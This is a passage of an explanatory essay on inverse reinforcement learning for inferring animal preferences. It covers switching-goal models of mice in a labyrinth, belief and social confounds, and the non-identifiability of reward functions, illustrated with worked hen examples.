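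Ke and colleagues tried two to five internal states, found that three fitted best, and called them water, home and explore. The full model predicted held-out moves better than a fixed reward and better than versions without one or both kinds of history. On a scale from 0 to 1, the water map gave a reward of 1.0 for arriving at the port, 0.7 for staying there and 0.9 for leaving. The researchers attribute the high reward for leaving to the 90-second limit. That seems right, but it means that the fitted reward partly describes the port, and taking it literally could lead someone to conclude wrongly that thirsty mice enjoy leaving water. The model has no clock, so it can only represent "the water has run out for now" as a reward for walking away.

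Ke and colleagues also analysed mice wandering around an empty arena, using 159 sequences of short actions such as grooming, sniffing and pausing. Here, though, a reward that depended on the previous action made predictions worse. They suspect this was because they had merged repeated actions when preparing the data, which removed information about timing. The best version of the model had five internal states. Two of them strongly rewarded pausing and became more common as the sequences went on, which fits an earlier finding that the mice gradually slowed down.

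A memory of two locations is still short, so *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, May 2026) replaces it with a recurrent neural network that keeps a running summary of everything the mouse has done so far. At each step, the network assigns a probability to each intention, and the program combines these probabilities with how well each intention explains the mouse's move. The program then refits the rewards by the direct method that Zhu and colleagues used.

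Sheng and colleagues tested the model on the same 238 stretches and again reported the intentions water, home and explore. The held-out log-likelihood was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are natural logarithms per step, the new model typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of about 52%, up from 48%. They also penalised rapid changes of intention for the mice, but not in their other experiments, so the tidy stretches of "water" and "home" in their results are partly due to the penalties.

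### How many goals does a mouse have?

These methods gave different answers for the same ten water-restricted mice:

| Study | Data | Reward maps | What the maps favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashwood and colleagues | 200 similar trips | 2 | Water; home |
| Zhu and colleagues | The same 200 trips | 2 | Water; home |
| Jha and colleagues | Each mouse's recording after 20 minutes | 3 per mouse | Water; two kinds of exploration |
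| Ke and colleagues | 238 long stretches | 3 | Water; home; exploration |
| Sheng and colleagues | The same 238 stretches | 3 | Water; home; exploration |

All five found water, which is reassuring, but they disagree about the rest. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of data. The 200 similar trips add up to about 4,000 seconds, while Jha and colleagues used roughly 150,000 seconds from the same mice. The clustering algorithm kept less than 3% of the recording and selected trips that looked alike, so it could easily have left out most of the exploration. It is less clear why Jha and colleagues reported no home map. They favoured similar rewards at neighbouring locations, which may have blurred the home map, although it did not blur away the water.

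Choosing the number of internal states also requires judgement. Held-out prediction often keeps improving slightly as researchers add states, so they look for the point at which it levels off. Sheng and colleagues found that it levelled off at four intentions but used three. They did so because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, with exploration as a third category, and because three allowed a direct comparison with SWIRL. These are sensible reasons for a methods paper, but they are not evidence that mice have three goals.

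Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that setting the number by hand lets researchers choose how finely to divide an animal's intentions, depending on their expertise and interests. In their second experiment, nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts. Only one spout gave water, and the experimenters moved the water to the other spout once a mouse was choosing correctly often enough. Both two and three intentions were reasonable by the information criterion, and the researchers picked three because it made more biological sense to them.

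If the number of inferred goals depends partly on the chosen resolution, nobody should read it as a count of the animal's preferences. Fits with different numbers of goals can both be valid, just as a map of a country can show 10 regions or 50. But if a rule gave each inferred goal an equal vote, exploration would get one of three votes under Ke and colleagues' fit and two of three under Jha and colleagues', for the same mice.

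### Where "thirsty" comes from

The program returns numbered reward maps, and the researchers name them. Some names stay close to the data. Ke and colleagues did not tell their program where the water port was, so "water" fairly describes a map that peaks there. "Thirsty" goes beyond what the map shows, because it describes the mouse's condition.

That inference is plausible for mice kept short of water, but the labyrinth data support it less than they might seem to. The mice that were not short of water had no water map, but they also had no water port, so the comparison can't separate the effect of thirst from the effect of having somewhere to drink. A third group with plenty of water and a working port would have helped. In the worm experiments, by contrast, the fed and starved worms crawled on the same kind of plate.

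The home map can be labelled in different ways. Zhu and colleagues call the mouse that goes home "tired", while Wang and colleagues suggest that it wants shelter. The mouse might also go home because it has finished drinking and has nothing else to do. All of these motives would produce a peak at the same location, but anyone who wanted to help the mouse would need to do something different for each. Researchers could test the labels against something other than movement, such as how much a mouse has drunk or whether it sleeps when it gets home.

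"Explore" is the hardest label to assess. Before fitting their own model, Wang and colleagues used an earlier method to sort the trajectories into three modes, and the exploration mode contains whatever was left after water-seeking and home-seeking. Its reward map was fairly even across the maze. Under softmax choice, a completely even reward map makes a mouse wander at random, so the program would return an even map both for a mouse that loves exploring and for one with no particular goal. The second group of mice provides better evidence. They left home over a hundred times each with no water to find, which suggests that something about the maze attracted them.

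### Does better prediction mean a better reward?

Models with fixed rewards did worse than models with changing rewards in every comparison on these mice. This is good evidence that one reward per location can't describe what the mice did, but much weaker evidence that any particular set of changing rewards is correct.

In simulations, researchers know the true reward, so they can check whether a model recovers it. Ke and colleagues simulated an agent that alternated between going home and visiting a water port that gave water once per visit. All four versions of their switching model predicted the agent's moves better than a fixed reward did, but only the full version recovered the true rewards accurately. A model that predicts behaviour better than a fixed reward can therefore still be wrong about what the agent wants.

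The same could be true of the real mice. When Ke and colleagues let the reward depend on three or four locations instead of two, held-out prediction improved further. They still interpreted the two-location version, because the three- and four-location versions divided the recordings into almost the same internal states. That is a reasonable argument for the divisions, but it doesn't show that the rewards within each state would stay the same.

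Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that was either heading for a destination or giving up and returning to the start. Their own method predicted the agent's moves better overall than the smooth method did. With one setting, though, the smooth method came closer to the agent's values when the agent was heading for the destination, with an error of 2.97 against 5.58, but it did badly on the other goal. So a model that predicts moves better overall can be less accurate about one of the goals.

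Part of the problem is that if every action at every location has its own reward, some reward function will reproduce any set of choice probabilities exactly. Good prediction then shows mainly that the program has estimated the probabilities well. The empty-arena data offer some evidence that the rewards are real, because Ke and colleagues' reward models predicted behaviour there better than standard models that divide it into segments without using rewards. But they also point out that, in this set-up, the two kinds of model can represent the same behaviour. The advantage presumably comes from how rewards guide the fit when data are limited, which is useful but doesn't prove that mice have those rewards.

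Wang and colleagues state that nobody knows the true rewards for real mice, so they test their method against rewards inferred from the trajectories, which they treat as "effective ground truth". Their model builds each reward from *motifs*, reusable patterns of movement it learns from how the animal gets from place to place. In a simulation with known rewards, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. For the mice, they made idealised maps with rewards only at the port, only at home, or spread evenly, and found that both the earlier inferred rewards and their own had a correlation of about 0.4 with these maps. Two maps can each have that correlation with a third and still differ a good deal from each other. Since the three modes were an input to the method, its results can't independently confirm that there are three.

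### Which of the rewards is the preference?

Suppose someone accepts one of these fits and wants to give a mouse what it prefers. The fit contains one reward for water, one for home and one or two for exploring, and these rewards favour different things.

The simplest rule is to act on whichever reward is active now. A mouse that is probably thirsty gets water, and one that is probably exploring is left alone. This works for small decisions, but not for designing a cage that the mouse will live in for a year. The rule also treats water as all the mouse wants during a 14-second spell of water-seeking, then gives water no value when the spell ends. On Ashwood and colleagues' model, that would be a mistake, because the goals add together and a mouse heading home can still have some desire for water. On the switching models, the desire for water has no effect until the mouse switches back.

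Another rule is to weight each reward by how much time the mouse spends pursuing it. For Jha and colleagues' mice, exploration would outweigh water by about two to one, even though experimenters had kept the animals short of water. Time is a poor guide to importance because a mouse that knows the way can reach the water port in a few seconds, and the port limits how often it can drink. If the researchers had moved the water further away, the mice would probably have spent longer seeking it, without necessarily wanting it more.

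Comparing the sizes of the rewards seems more promising but is still ambiguous because, as with the hen, the size of a fitted reward also reflects how consistently the animal chooses. In Jha and colleagues' two example mice, the scale for the water map is twice as high as the scales for the exploration maps, which could partly reflect more consistent choices. Ke and colleagues rescaled their maps to run from 0 to 1 for display, so the heights of those maps can't be compared.

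Some of the rewards may also be means to others. In the experiment with two spouts, Zhu and colleagues found an "exploration" intention under which mice switched spouts whether or not they had just received water. It appeared mostly after the water had moved. The fitted model assigns switching its own reward, but a thirsty mouse might well switch only to find out where the water is. If so, treating exploration as a separate preference would count the desire for water twice. However, mice in the labyrinth explored even with no water to find, which suggests that mice sometimes value exploration for itself.

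The most defensible option is probably to treat all the rewards as one preference that depends on the animal's condition, such as wanting water when thirsty and home when tired. This is mathematically easy, because adding the internal state to the location turns several reward functions into a single function of both. It also matches how people talk about preferences, since we wouldn't say that someone who wants soup in winter and ice cream in summer has changed their mind about food.

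But this combined function can't be used to compare one internal state with another. Suppose it gives a thirsty mouse 5 at the port and 0 elsewhere, and gives an exploring mouse 2 in every corridor. Adding 100 to all the thirsty rewards wouldn't change any predicted move, because the mouse only compares locations within its current state. But the mouse would then do best when thirsty, whereas before it might have done better exploring. We therefore can't learn from the fit whether a mouse would rather be thirsty with a water port nearby or not be thirsty at all, which a keeper would want to know.

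An animal's behaviour could show that it plans for changes in its goals, for example if it drinks before it gets thirsty. The models can't represent this kind of planning. When Jha and colleagues calculate the value of each location, they assume that the mouse will stay in its present internal state, and the equations of Ashwood and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues make the same assumption. If a mouse drank to prepare for a long exploration, the models would classify it as thirsty.

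## What if the animal acts on mistaken beliefs, or on what other animals do?

Suppose a farmer puts a tray of mealworms behind an opaque flap in a hen's pen, and the hen pushes through the flap in only 20% of trials. She may not care for mealworms, or she may love them but not know they are there.

With softmax choice, her log-odds of pushing are

ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39 = c × (b × r − e)

where c is her choice consistency, b the probability she gives to finding mealworms, r their reward, e the effort of pushing, and staying put counts as 0. If c is 1 and e is 2, then b × r is 0.61. A hen who is certain of the mealworms must value them at 0.61, while a hen who thinks there is one chance in ten must value them at 6.1. The observer knows the tray is full. Ordinary IRL assumes that the hen knows it too, so it returns 0.61 for both hens.

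Changing what the hen knows would help, but recording more trials of the same kind wouldn't. If the farmer fits a glass flap, both hens can see the food, so b becomes 1. The first hen still pushes through 20% of the time, but the second now does so 98% of the time.

The mistake can also go the other way. If the farmer takes the tray away and the hen keeps pushing through the opaque flap, a model that assumes she knows the tray is gone will assign a reward to pushing the flap. Similarly, a thirsty mouse in the labyrinth that hasn't yet found the water port moves like one that doesn't want water. Jha and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the early part of each recording.

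The hen might also be able to find out but not bother. Rawat and Rust describe models of "rational inattention", in which gathering information carries a penalty that the researcher estimates together with the reward.

### Fitting the beliefs along with the reward

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assumed that the animal acts rationally according to its own model of the world, which may be wrong, instead of assuming that it knows how its surroundings work. They estimated this model together with the animal's rewards and costs.

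Their example is a foraging task with two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box. The animal can't see the food, only a colour on each box that tends to be redder when there is food inside. It can press a button to open a box, walk to the other box, or rest in between. Its decisions therefore depend partly on a belief, the probability it assigns to each box containing food. Mathematicians call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process.

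Leaving the colours aside, the belief about a box changes at each step according to

b′ = b × (1 − d) + (1 − b) × a

where a is the chance that food appears in an empty box and d the chance that existing food disappears. After opening a box, the animal knows it is empty, so b is 0. In the simulation, the first box really had a = 0.15 and d = 0.05, so a forager with correct beliefs would put the chance of food at 15% after one step, 27% after two and 37% after three. Wu and colleagues gave their simulated forager the mistaken values 0.2 and 0.1, which give 20%, 34% and 44%.

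Food gave a reward of 1 and pressing the button carried a penalty of 0.3. If the forager considered only the immediate payoff, it would press once it believed the chance of food was above 30%, which takes three steps with correct beliefs and two with the mistaken ones. An observer who assumed that its beliefs were correct would think it had pressed at a 27% chance of food, and would wrongly infer that the penalty was less than 0.27.

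To avoid this error, Wu and colleagues used expectation-maximisation, as in the models of switching goals. Their program alternates between inferring the forager's hidden beliefs and refitting the forager's assumed rates, rewards and costs. It can separate beliefs from costs because beliefs change with the evidence, while the cost of a press stays the same.

From 5,000 time steps, the program recovered values close to the true ones, and the remaining errors partly offset each other. The fitted forager expected food to appear more readily and disappear less readily than the simulated one did, which would make it press more often, but it also had a higher penalty for pressing, so the two foragers behaved very similarly. Even when the method works well, an error about what an animal believes can be masked by an opposite error about what it wants or wants to avoid.

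Wu, Kwon and colleagues extended the approach to brain activity in *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020). They tested it on artificial neural network activity rather than recordings from a real brain, having trained the network to forage, according to a seminar abstract by Pitkow. They again recovered the beliefs and rewards of simulated foragers, and also found where the beliefs appeared in the network's activity.

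### Catching fireflies

In the two-box task, the experimenter sees the same colours as the animal, but often nobody else knows what an animal has perceived. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) dealt with this in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, using a virtual-reality task in which a target, the "firefly", blinks briefly on the ground. The animal earns a reward if it steers to where the target was and stops close enough. There are no landmarks, so it must estimate its position from how the ground seems to flow past, and its estimate gets less certain as it moves.

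An animal that stops short of its goal might think it has arrived, or it might find further travel not worth the effort. To compare such explanations, Kwon and colleagues trained a neural network on a family of possible animals with different beliefs, perceptual noise and rewards. Given any member of the family, the network returns that animal's best action. The researchers then searched for the member that makes the recorded paths most probable, averaging over many guesses about what the animal perceived on the way.

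With 500 recorded journeys, the estimates closely matched the true values, but the travellers were again simulated. They planned rationally within the assumed family of models, so the test shows that the program works when its assumptions hold. A real animal might instead follow a habit, such as pressing a button every ten seconds, and the program would still return the beliefs and costs that made the habit look most rational.

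Kwon and colleagues call such behaviour "rational but not optimal". The phrase is useful, but it needs a limit on what the animal could believe, since almost any action is rational given strange enough beliefs. Wu and colleagues set the limit by assuming their forager knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about the numbers. They suggest a wider family of models could include superstitions, such as a belief that the two boxes fill together. This would make the model more realistic but would also give the program more ways to explain the same presses.

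*Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reported the method's first use on experimental data, from monkeys that steered towards targets with a joystick. The fitted model showed how a monkey changed the weight it gave to its senses when the controls responded unexpectedly. It also indicated that the monkey valued targets straight ahead more than those off to the side.

I would be cautious about reading that second result as a preference for one kind of target. If both kinds gave the same reward, the difference might come from the effort of turning or the difficulty of tracking something off to one side. The model has an advantage over ordinary IRL because it includes action costs and perceptual noise, but the two-box simulation showed that errors in such quantities can offset one another. The conference abstract doesn't report how accurate the fit was or how large the difference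 was. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) later addressed the same confusion by separating perceptual uncertainty from action costs, but its behavioural data come from two human tasks.

### Two mice that must meet

Other animals create a similar problem, because what an animal does depends on what it expects them to do. For example, a mouse might get a reward of 1 only if it and its partner go to the same zone, left or right. If it expects its partner to go left 70% of the time, its expected reward is 0.7 for going left and 0.3 for going right. With a choice consistency of 5, it goes left 88% of the time. A model that leaves out the partner would assign the left zone a reward 0.4 higher than the right, even though the mouse doesn't care which zone it is in.

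Competition can mislead reward inference in the same way. *Mice dynamically adapt to opponents in competitive multi-player games* reports that mice foraging against opponents sometimes shifted towards safer options with lower payouts, based on where they and their opponents were. If the model left out the opponents, the mice would seem to prefer small payouts.

In October 2026, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, presented a method that infers a separate reward function for each animal in a group. The value of an animal's action is an average over what it expects its partner to do:

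Q̄(s, a) = Σ μ(a′ | s) × Q(s, a, a′)

Here a is the animal's action, a′ is the partner's, and μ(a′ | s) is the probability the animal gives to a′ in situation s. In the example, averaging over the partner's actions turns a payout of 1 into 0.7 on the left and 0.3 on the right. Softmax choice then applies to the averaged values.

As in the bird studies, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and each animal has its own weights. For every action, a neural network predicts the discounted future total of each feature. Multiplying these totals by an animal's weights and adding the results gives the action's value to that animal.

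The program trains the network to score the animal's actual move higher than alternative moves taken from elsewhere in the recording. It also trains the network to make its predicted totals consistent over time, so that the total from now equals the features at the next moment plus the discounted total from then on. The program can therefore work from a fixed recording, without a simulator of the arena or further experiments.

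However, Zhang and colleagues assume that each animal's expectations match how its partner tends to behave, whereas inverse rational control models one animal that can be wrong about its surroundings. Zhang and colleagues leave estimating those expectations together with the rewards to future work. Some of the same researchers had tried to infer animals' expectations of each other in *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*, which found that monkeys' inferred predictions about each other correlated with their social hierarchy.

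### How close do the inferred rewards come?

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on three simulated games with known rewards. In one, two agents had to cover two landmarks between them. In another, an agent tried to reach a target while an adversary got in its way. In the third, two agents could each collect a private gem worth 1 or jointly collect a purple gem worth 6. When the agents could move freely in any direction, the inferred rewards had these correlations with the true ones:

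| Simulated agent | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks (average of two) | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Reaching the target | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Adversary | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Collecting gems, red | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Collecting gems, blue | 0.64 | 0.31 |

A linear correlation of 0.34 means that the inferred reward accounts for about 12% of the variation in the true reward, and 0.83 means about 69%. The rank correlations, which measure whether the method puts situations in the right order, are lower. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many situations had nearly equal rewards, so small errors reversed their order. If so, many of the reversals would matter little to the animal. But someone who wants to know which of two situations an animal prefers needs the order, and the method often got it wrong here.

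As with the simulated agents in the studies of switching goals, good predictions did not guarantee an accurate reward. In a version of the target game with a fixed set of moves, a rival method called MAMQL produced an agent that scored −7.44, close to the expert's −7.23, but the reward MAMQL inferred for that agent had almost no correlation with the true one. MAMQL reconstructs its rewards in a separate step, which may explain the mismatch. Another rival, MA-AIRL, imitated the expert less well, at −7.89, but its inferred reward had a correlation of 0.58. Zhang and colleagues' method did better than both, with a score of −7.32 and a correlation of 0.85.

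They then applied it to recordings of five pairs of mice. In *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had trained the mice on a task in which both had to go to the same reward zone to get a reward. The pairs settled into stable roles, with one mouse leading and the other following.

A mouse's reward could depend on almost anything in the arena, so Zhang and colleagues restricted it to three components: the mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The leaders' rewards depended mainly on their own position, while the followers' rewards rose steeply as they got close to their partners. At one short distance, the followers' reward for closeness was significantly higher than the leaders' (p = 0.026).

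With only five pairs and a test at a single distance, that is modest evidence that the roles differ. Some difference was also to be expected, since a follower is by definition a mouse that goes where its partner goes. It is harder to establish how much the follower values being close to its partner.

Followers may like company, but a follower that cared only about the reward would also have a reason to stay close, because the mice earned it only when they were together in a zone. The model adds up separate contributions from place and distance, and no such sum can exactly represent whether both mice are in the same reward zone. A desire for the reward could therefore show up in the model as a liking for certain places plus a liking for the partner.

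The follower might also not understand the task. *Involvement of prelimbic cortex neurons and related circuits* found that, in a different cooperative task, follower rats tended to be more anxious than leaders and had more trouble understanding what to do. It makes sense for a confused animal to stay near a partner that seems to know where to go, whether or not it enjoys the partner's company.

Cheng and colleagues provide evidence that the roles involve more than movement patterns. When they disrupted activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, the mice cooperated less well, particularly when the disrupted mouse was the follower. The mice also changed how much they relied on cues from their partners. This supports the idea that followers use information about their partners, but leaves open whether they value being near those partners.

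Zhang and colleagues describe their result as a *compatible* reward, meaning that it makes the mice's recorded moves more likely than the alternatives, given the assumed expectations. They accept that other rewards could do the same, and they do not claim to have found the mice's true rewards.

### Following in a herd or flock

Suppose our hen now lives in a flock and picks litter 80% of the time when the rest of the flock is on litter. With a choice consistency of 1, her total reward is 1.39 higher on litter than on wire, but that difference combines the effects of the floor and the company. If the flock never leaves the litter, we can't tell how much each contributes, however long we record her.

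If the flock sometimes moves to the wire, the effects of floor and company can be separated. Suppose the hen then picks litter only 40% of the time, which gives log-odds of −0.41. Both floor and company favoured litter before, but now company favours the wire. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives litter an advantage of 0.49 as a floor, and half the difference gives company an effect of 0.90. The hen does prefer litter, but a model that left out the flock and used only the days when the flock was on litter would have estimated that preference at nearly three times its actual strength.

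Researchers can create this kind of variation deliberately. *Dissecting the Neurocognitive Architecture of Joint Action* reports that researchers swapped the positions of paired mice, keeping the partners together, and found that the mice coordinated relative to their own bodies. *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies* reports that rats foraging in pairs coordinated less well when researchers deprived them of sensory cues. If a cow kept going to the same corner of a field when she couldn't see, hear or smell the herd, that would be better evidence that she likes the corner. Villin and Dimitrakakis used a related approach for a different problem, and found that placing agents in different groups let them reliably separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others.

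Following also affects how much evidence a herd provides. If twenty cows are in one corner, one may have chosen it and the other nineteen may have followed her. In that case, the recording contains only one choice of a place, because the other cows were choosing company. Moving the whole herd to another corner might then leave most of the cows no worse off, but separating them would be worse for them.

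An animal can also be mistaken about what other animals will do. For example, a dominant hen might have stopped pecking a subordinate one at a feeder. The subordinate values the feeder at 2 and a peck at −10, and she still expects to be pecked on half her visits. Visiting is therefore worth −3 to her, and with a choice consistency of 1 she visits in only about 5% of trials, so she has little chance to learn that the pecking has stopped. A method that infers her expectations from the dominant hen's recent behaviour would assume that she expects no pecking, and would assign the feeder itself a reward of −3. A keeper who relied on that estimate might remove a feeder that she wants to use.

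## Can behaviour ever determine a single reward function?

Observers misread the subordinate hen at the feeder because they didn't know what she expected. Suppose instead that a hen lives alone, is never thirsty, and knows exactly how her pen works, and that her observers have recorded her long enough to know the probability of each of her actions as precisely as they like. Many different reward functions would still predict exactly the same behaviour. This problem is called *non-identifiability*. More recording of the same kind doesn't reduce it, but extra assumptions or different experiments can remove some of it.

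### Rewards that explain too much

If a hen always chooses her best option, a reward function of zero everywhere fits everything she does, because every action ties for best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this observation to Russell's 1998 paper. A reward function that gives 1 to the action she takes in each state and 0 to every other action also fits, but is hardly more useful. Ng and Russell's early algorithm chose, among the reward functions that fit, the one that most clearly separates her policy from the alternatives. But nothing in the hen's behaviour favours that reward function over the others.

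Assuming softmax choice narrows down the possible reward functions better. With two actions available on each floor, an all-zero reward predicts that the hen will choose each one half the time, so we can rule it out if she picks litter 80% of the time.

The scale and the zero point remain undetermined, as in the opening example. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of ambiguity "representational" and consider it superficial, since it never changes which option the hen prefers. They are right about one hen choosing between two floors, but the ambiguity matters to someone who wants to compare two hens or to know whether a hen's life is good at all.

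### A reward that keeps the hen in her cage

There is a less obvious way to change the reward without changing the behaviour. Give each state s any number you like, called its potential and written Φ(s). Then add this to the reward for every move from s to s′:

γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Rawat and Rust credit the idea, *potential-based reward shaping*, to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues.

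For simplicity, we base the hen's reward on where she ends each minute. The reward is 1 if she ends it on litter, whether she just arrived or was already there, and 0 if she ends it in the cage. The discount factor is 0.9. We set Φ(litter) = 20 and Φ(cage) = 0.

| What she does | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on litter | 1 | 1 + 18 − 20 = −1 |
| Stays in the cage | 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 |
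| Crosses from cage to litter | 1 | 1 + 18 − 0 = 19 |
| Crosses from litter to cage | 0 | 0 + 0 − 20 = −20 |

Under the original reward, a hen on litter gets a discounted total of 10 if she stays for good and 9 if she leaves and comes straight back. Under the shaped reward, she gets −10 and −11. A hen in the cage gets 10 if she crosses now and 9 if she waits a minute, under either reward. Shaping subtracts 20 from every total that starts on litter and does not change the totals that start in the cage. The hen only compares the options available where she is, and those differ by 1 in every case, so her best policy and her softmax probabilities stay the same.

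This works for any potential. Whatever she gains from Φ on arriving somewhere is subtracted at the next step, so the potential terms all cancel except the potential of the place where she started.

If a machine looked after the hen by comparing average shaped reward per minute, keeping her on litter would score −1, letting her shuttle back and forth would score −0.5 and keeping her in the cage would score 0. Under the original reward, the same options scored 1, 0.5 and 0, so the shaped reward reverses the ranking. The machine would shut her in the cage, even though the shaped reward fits her behaviour perfectly.

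The error comes from adding up the reward differently from how it was fitted. If the machine discounted at 0.9 and included the reward of 19 for moving her, it would value the move to litter at 19 − 9 = 10 and leaving her in the cage at 0, so it would move her. The reward for staying on litter is 1 minus a tenth of Φ(litter), so the error reverses the ranking only when Φ(litter) is above 10.

The recording fits the shaped hen just as well, even though she gets a huge thrill from stepping onto litter, mildly dislikes being there and dreads leaving. Most people would find her hard to believe in because of what they think hens are like. Milder versions are quite believable. With Φ(litter) = 5, she gets 5.5 for arriving and 0.5 for each minute she stays, which could describe a hen who mostly values the start of a dust bath.

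### How many rewards fit?

Cao and colleagues worked out every reward function that fits a given softmax policy. In the notation used for the hen, with choice consistency c, they are

r(s, a) = ln P(a | s) / c + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any set of numbers at all, one for each state. Each choice of v gives one reward function that fits, and v turns out to be that reward's value function. The policy therefore carries no direct information about the values. Someone who knew them could read off the reward, and Cao and colleagues see the basic difficulty of IRL as separating what an animal gets now from what it expects later.

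The hen crosses from cage to litter 80% of the time and stays on litter 95% of the time. If c is 1 and v is zero everywhere, her rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities and their complements: −0.22 for crossing to litter, −1.61 for staying in the cage, −0.05 for staying on litter and −3.00 for leaving it. This solution, which Rawat and Rust call the trivial estimator, fits her behaviour perfectly but only restates it.

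A policy always leaves one number per state free in the reward function. The hen has four rewards, one for each action on each floor, but her policy gives only two independent numbers, because the probabilities on each floor add up to 1. That leaves two free. The mice's labyrinth, with 127 locations and four actions at each, would have 508 rewards and 381 independent probabilities, which leaves 127 free.

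This also affects predictions. Suppose other hens move in and block the gap on half of our hen's attempts to reach the litter. In the old pen every attempt succeeded, so an observer could have attached the shaped reward of 19 either to trying to cross or to arriving. She now needs two tries on average. If the reward is for trying, those tries earn 38 and going back to the cage loses her 20, so each round trip nets 18, and the model predicts that she will keep leaving the litter to try the gap again. If the reward is for arriving, the model predicts that she will stay on the litter, as it does with the original reward. Rawat and Rust warn economists about the same problem.

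### If nobody knows how the hen chooses

Everything so far assumes a known link between reward and behaviour, such as softmax choice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what can be inferred when that link is unknown. Their argument is about people but also applies to animals. They split an agent into a reward function and a *planner*, a decision rule that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both.

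Take a hen who always goes to litter. Each of these descriptions fits her:

- She likes litter and picks what she likes best.
- She dislikes litter and picks what she likes least.
- She wants nothing, and her rule is simply to go to litter.
- She values each thing she does for its own sake and never looks past the present moment.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function can be made to fit any policy by choosing a suitable decision rule. The proof takes one line, because a decision rule may ignore the reward. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that if a machine acts on behalf of an agent whose reward is completely unknown, then whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

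Preferring the simplest description does not rule out the silly ones, and most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why. They measure the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose someone has found a short, sensible description of the hen, with a plausible reward and a plausible decision rule. Running that program gives her policy. A few more lines can then declare that policy to be her decision rule and set her reward to zero, which gives a description in which she wants nothing. However short the sensible description is, this one can be nearly as short, because it can contain the sensible one as a part.

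Negating both the reward and the decision rule adds even less complexity. It turns a description of a hen that seeks what she likes into one of a hen that seeks what she hates, while predicting the same behaviour. No useful measure of simplicity would separate the two descriptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible description of a person is probably more complicated than the empty ones, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible description would have to include that difference. They offer this claim about complexity as a conjecture, and their whole argument depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define. The conjecture seems weaker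 for hens, whose biases may take less space to write down. Neither the sign reversal nor the example of the hen who wants nothing depends on it.

Observing more environments doesn't help either. A hen that picks what she likes most and a hen with the opposite preferences that picks what she likes least will make the same choices in every pen. This hardly matters for predicting behaviour, since both models make the same predictions. It becomes a problem when someone gives a machine the reward function from one of these models without the decision rule that went with it.

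Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about rewards or decision rules that no amount of observation can supply. They argue that people must already share some of these, because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational. It is less clear that people share reliable normative assumptions about hens. Every animal study described so far has still relied on the assumption that the animal tends to move towards whatever its reward function rates more highly.

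### Which ambiguities matter?

How much of this matters depends on what someone wants to do with the reward. If the decision rule, the discount factor and the hen's choice consistency relative to her rewards are settled, the remaining ambiguities have these effects:

| Use | Unknown scale | Unknown zero point | Unknown potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting her in the same pen | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
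| Choosing her next move for her, using her own discount factor | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| Predicting her in an altered pen | Harmless | Harmless | Harmful if the reward is for trying, harmless if it is for arriving |
| Comparing her average reward per minute in two pens | Harmless | Harmless | Can reverse the answer |
| Weighing her gain against another hen's loss | Can reverse the answer | Harmless | Can reverse the answer |
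| Judging whether her life is better than no life | Harmless | Can reverse the answer | Can reverse the answer |

Engineers usually care about the uses at the top. Someone concerned about the hen would want to make comparisons closer to those further down, which allow much less ambiguity in the reward function.

### Changing the pen

The disagreement over the blocked gap makes it harder to predict what the animal will do, but it can help researchers infer the reward function. If two reward functions predict different behaviour in a new pen, a researcher can build the pen and see which prediction is right.

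Cao and colleagues prove that if an observer sees an agent acting on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, the observer can determine the potential and recover the reward up to an added constant, which sets its zero point. The proof assumes that the agent follows a softmax choice rule and that the observer knows how consistently it chooses.

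The discount factor is the simpler case. At 0.9, the original and shaped rewards both gave the hen's better option an advantage of 1. If she discounted at 0.5 instead, the advantage would still be 1 under the original reward but 9 under the shaped reward. With c equal to 1, and assuming she expects to choose well afterwards, she would take the better option 73% of the time under the original reward and more than 99.9% of the time under the shaped reward, so a few dozen choices would be enough to distinguish the two rewards.

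Experimenters can't tell a hen to care less about the future, but they could end sessions at random. This would make later rewards less certain, which acts somewhat like a lower discount factor. It would work only if the hen learned how likely a session was to end, and if what happened after the session didn't depend on where she was standing when it ended.

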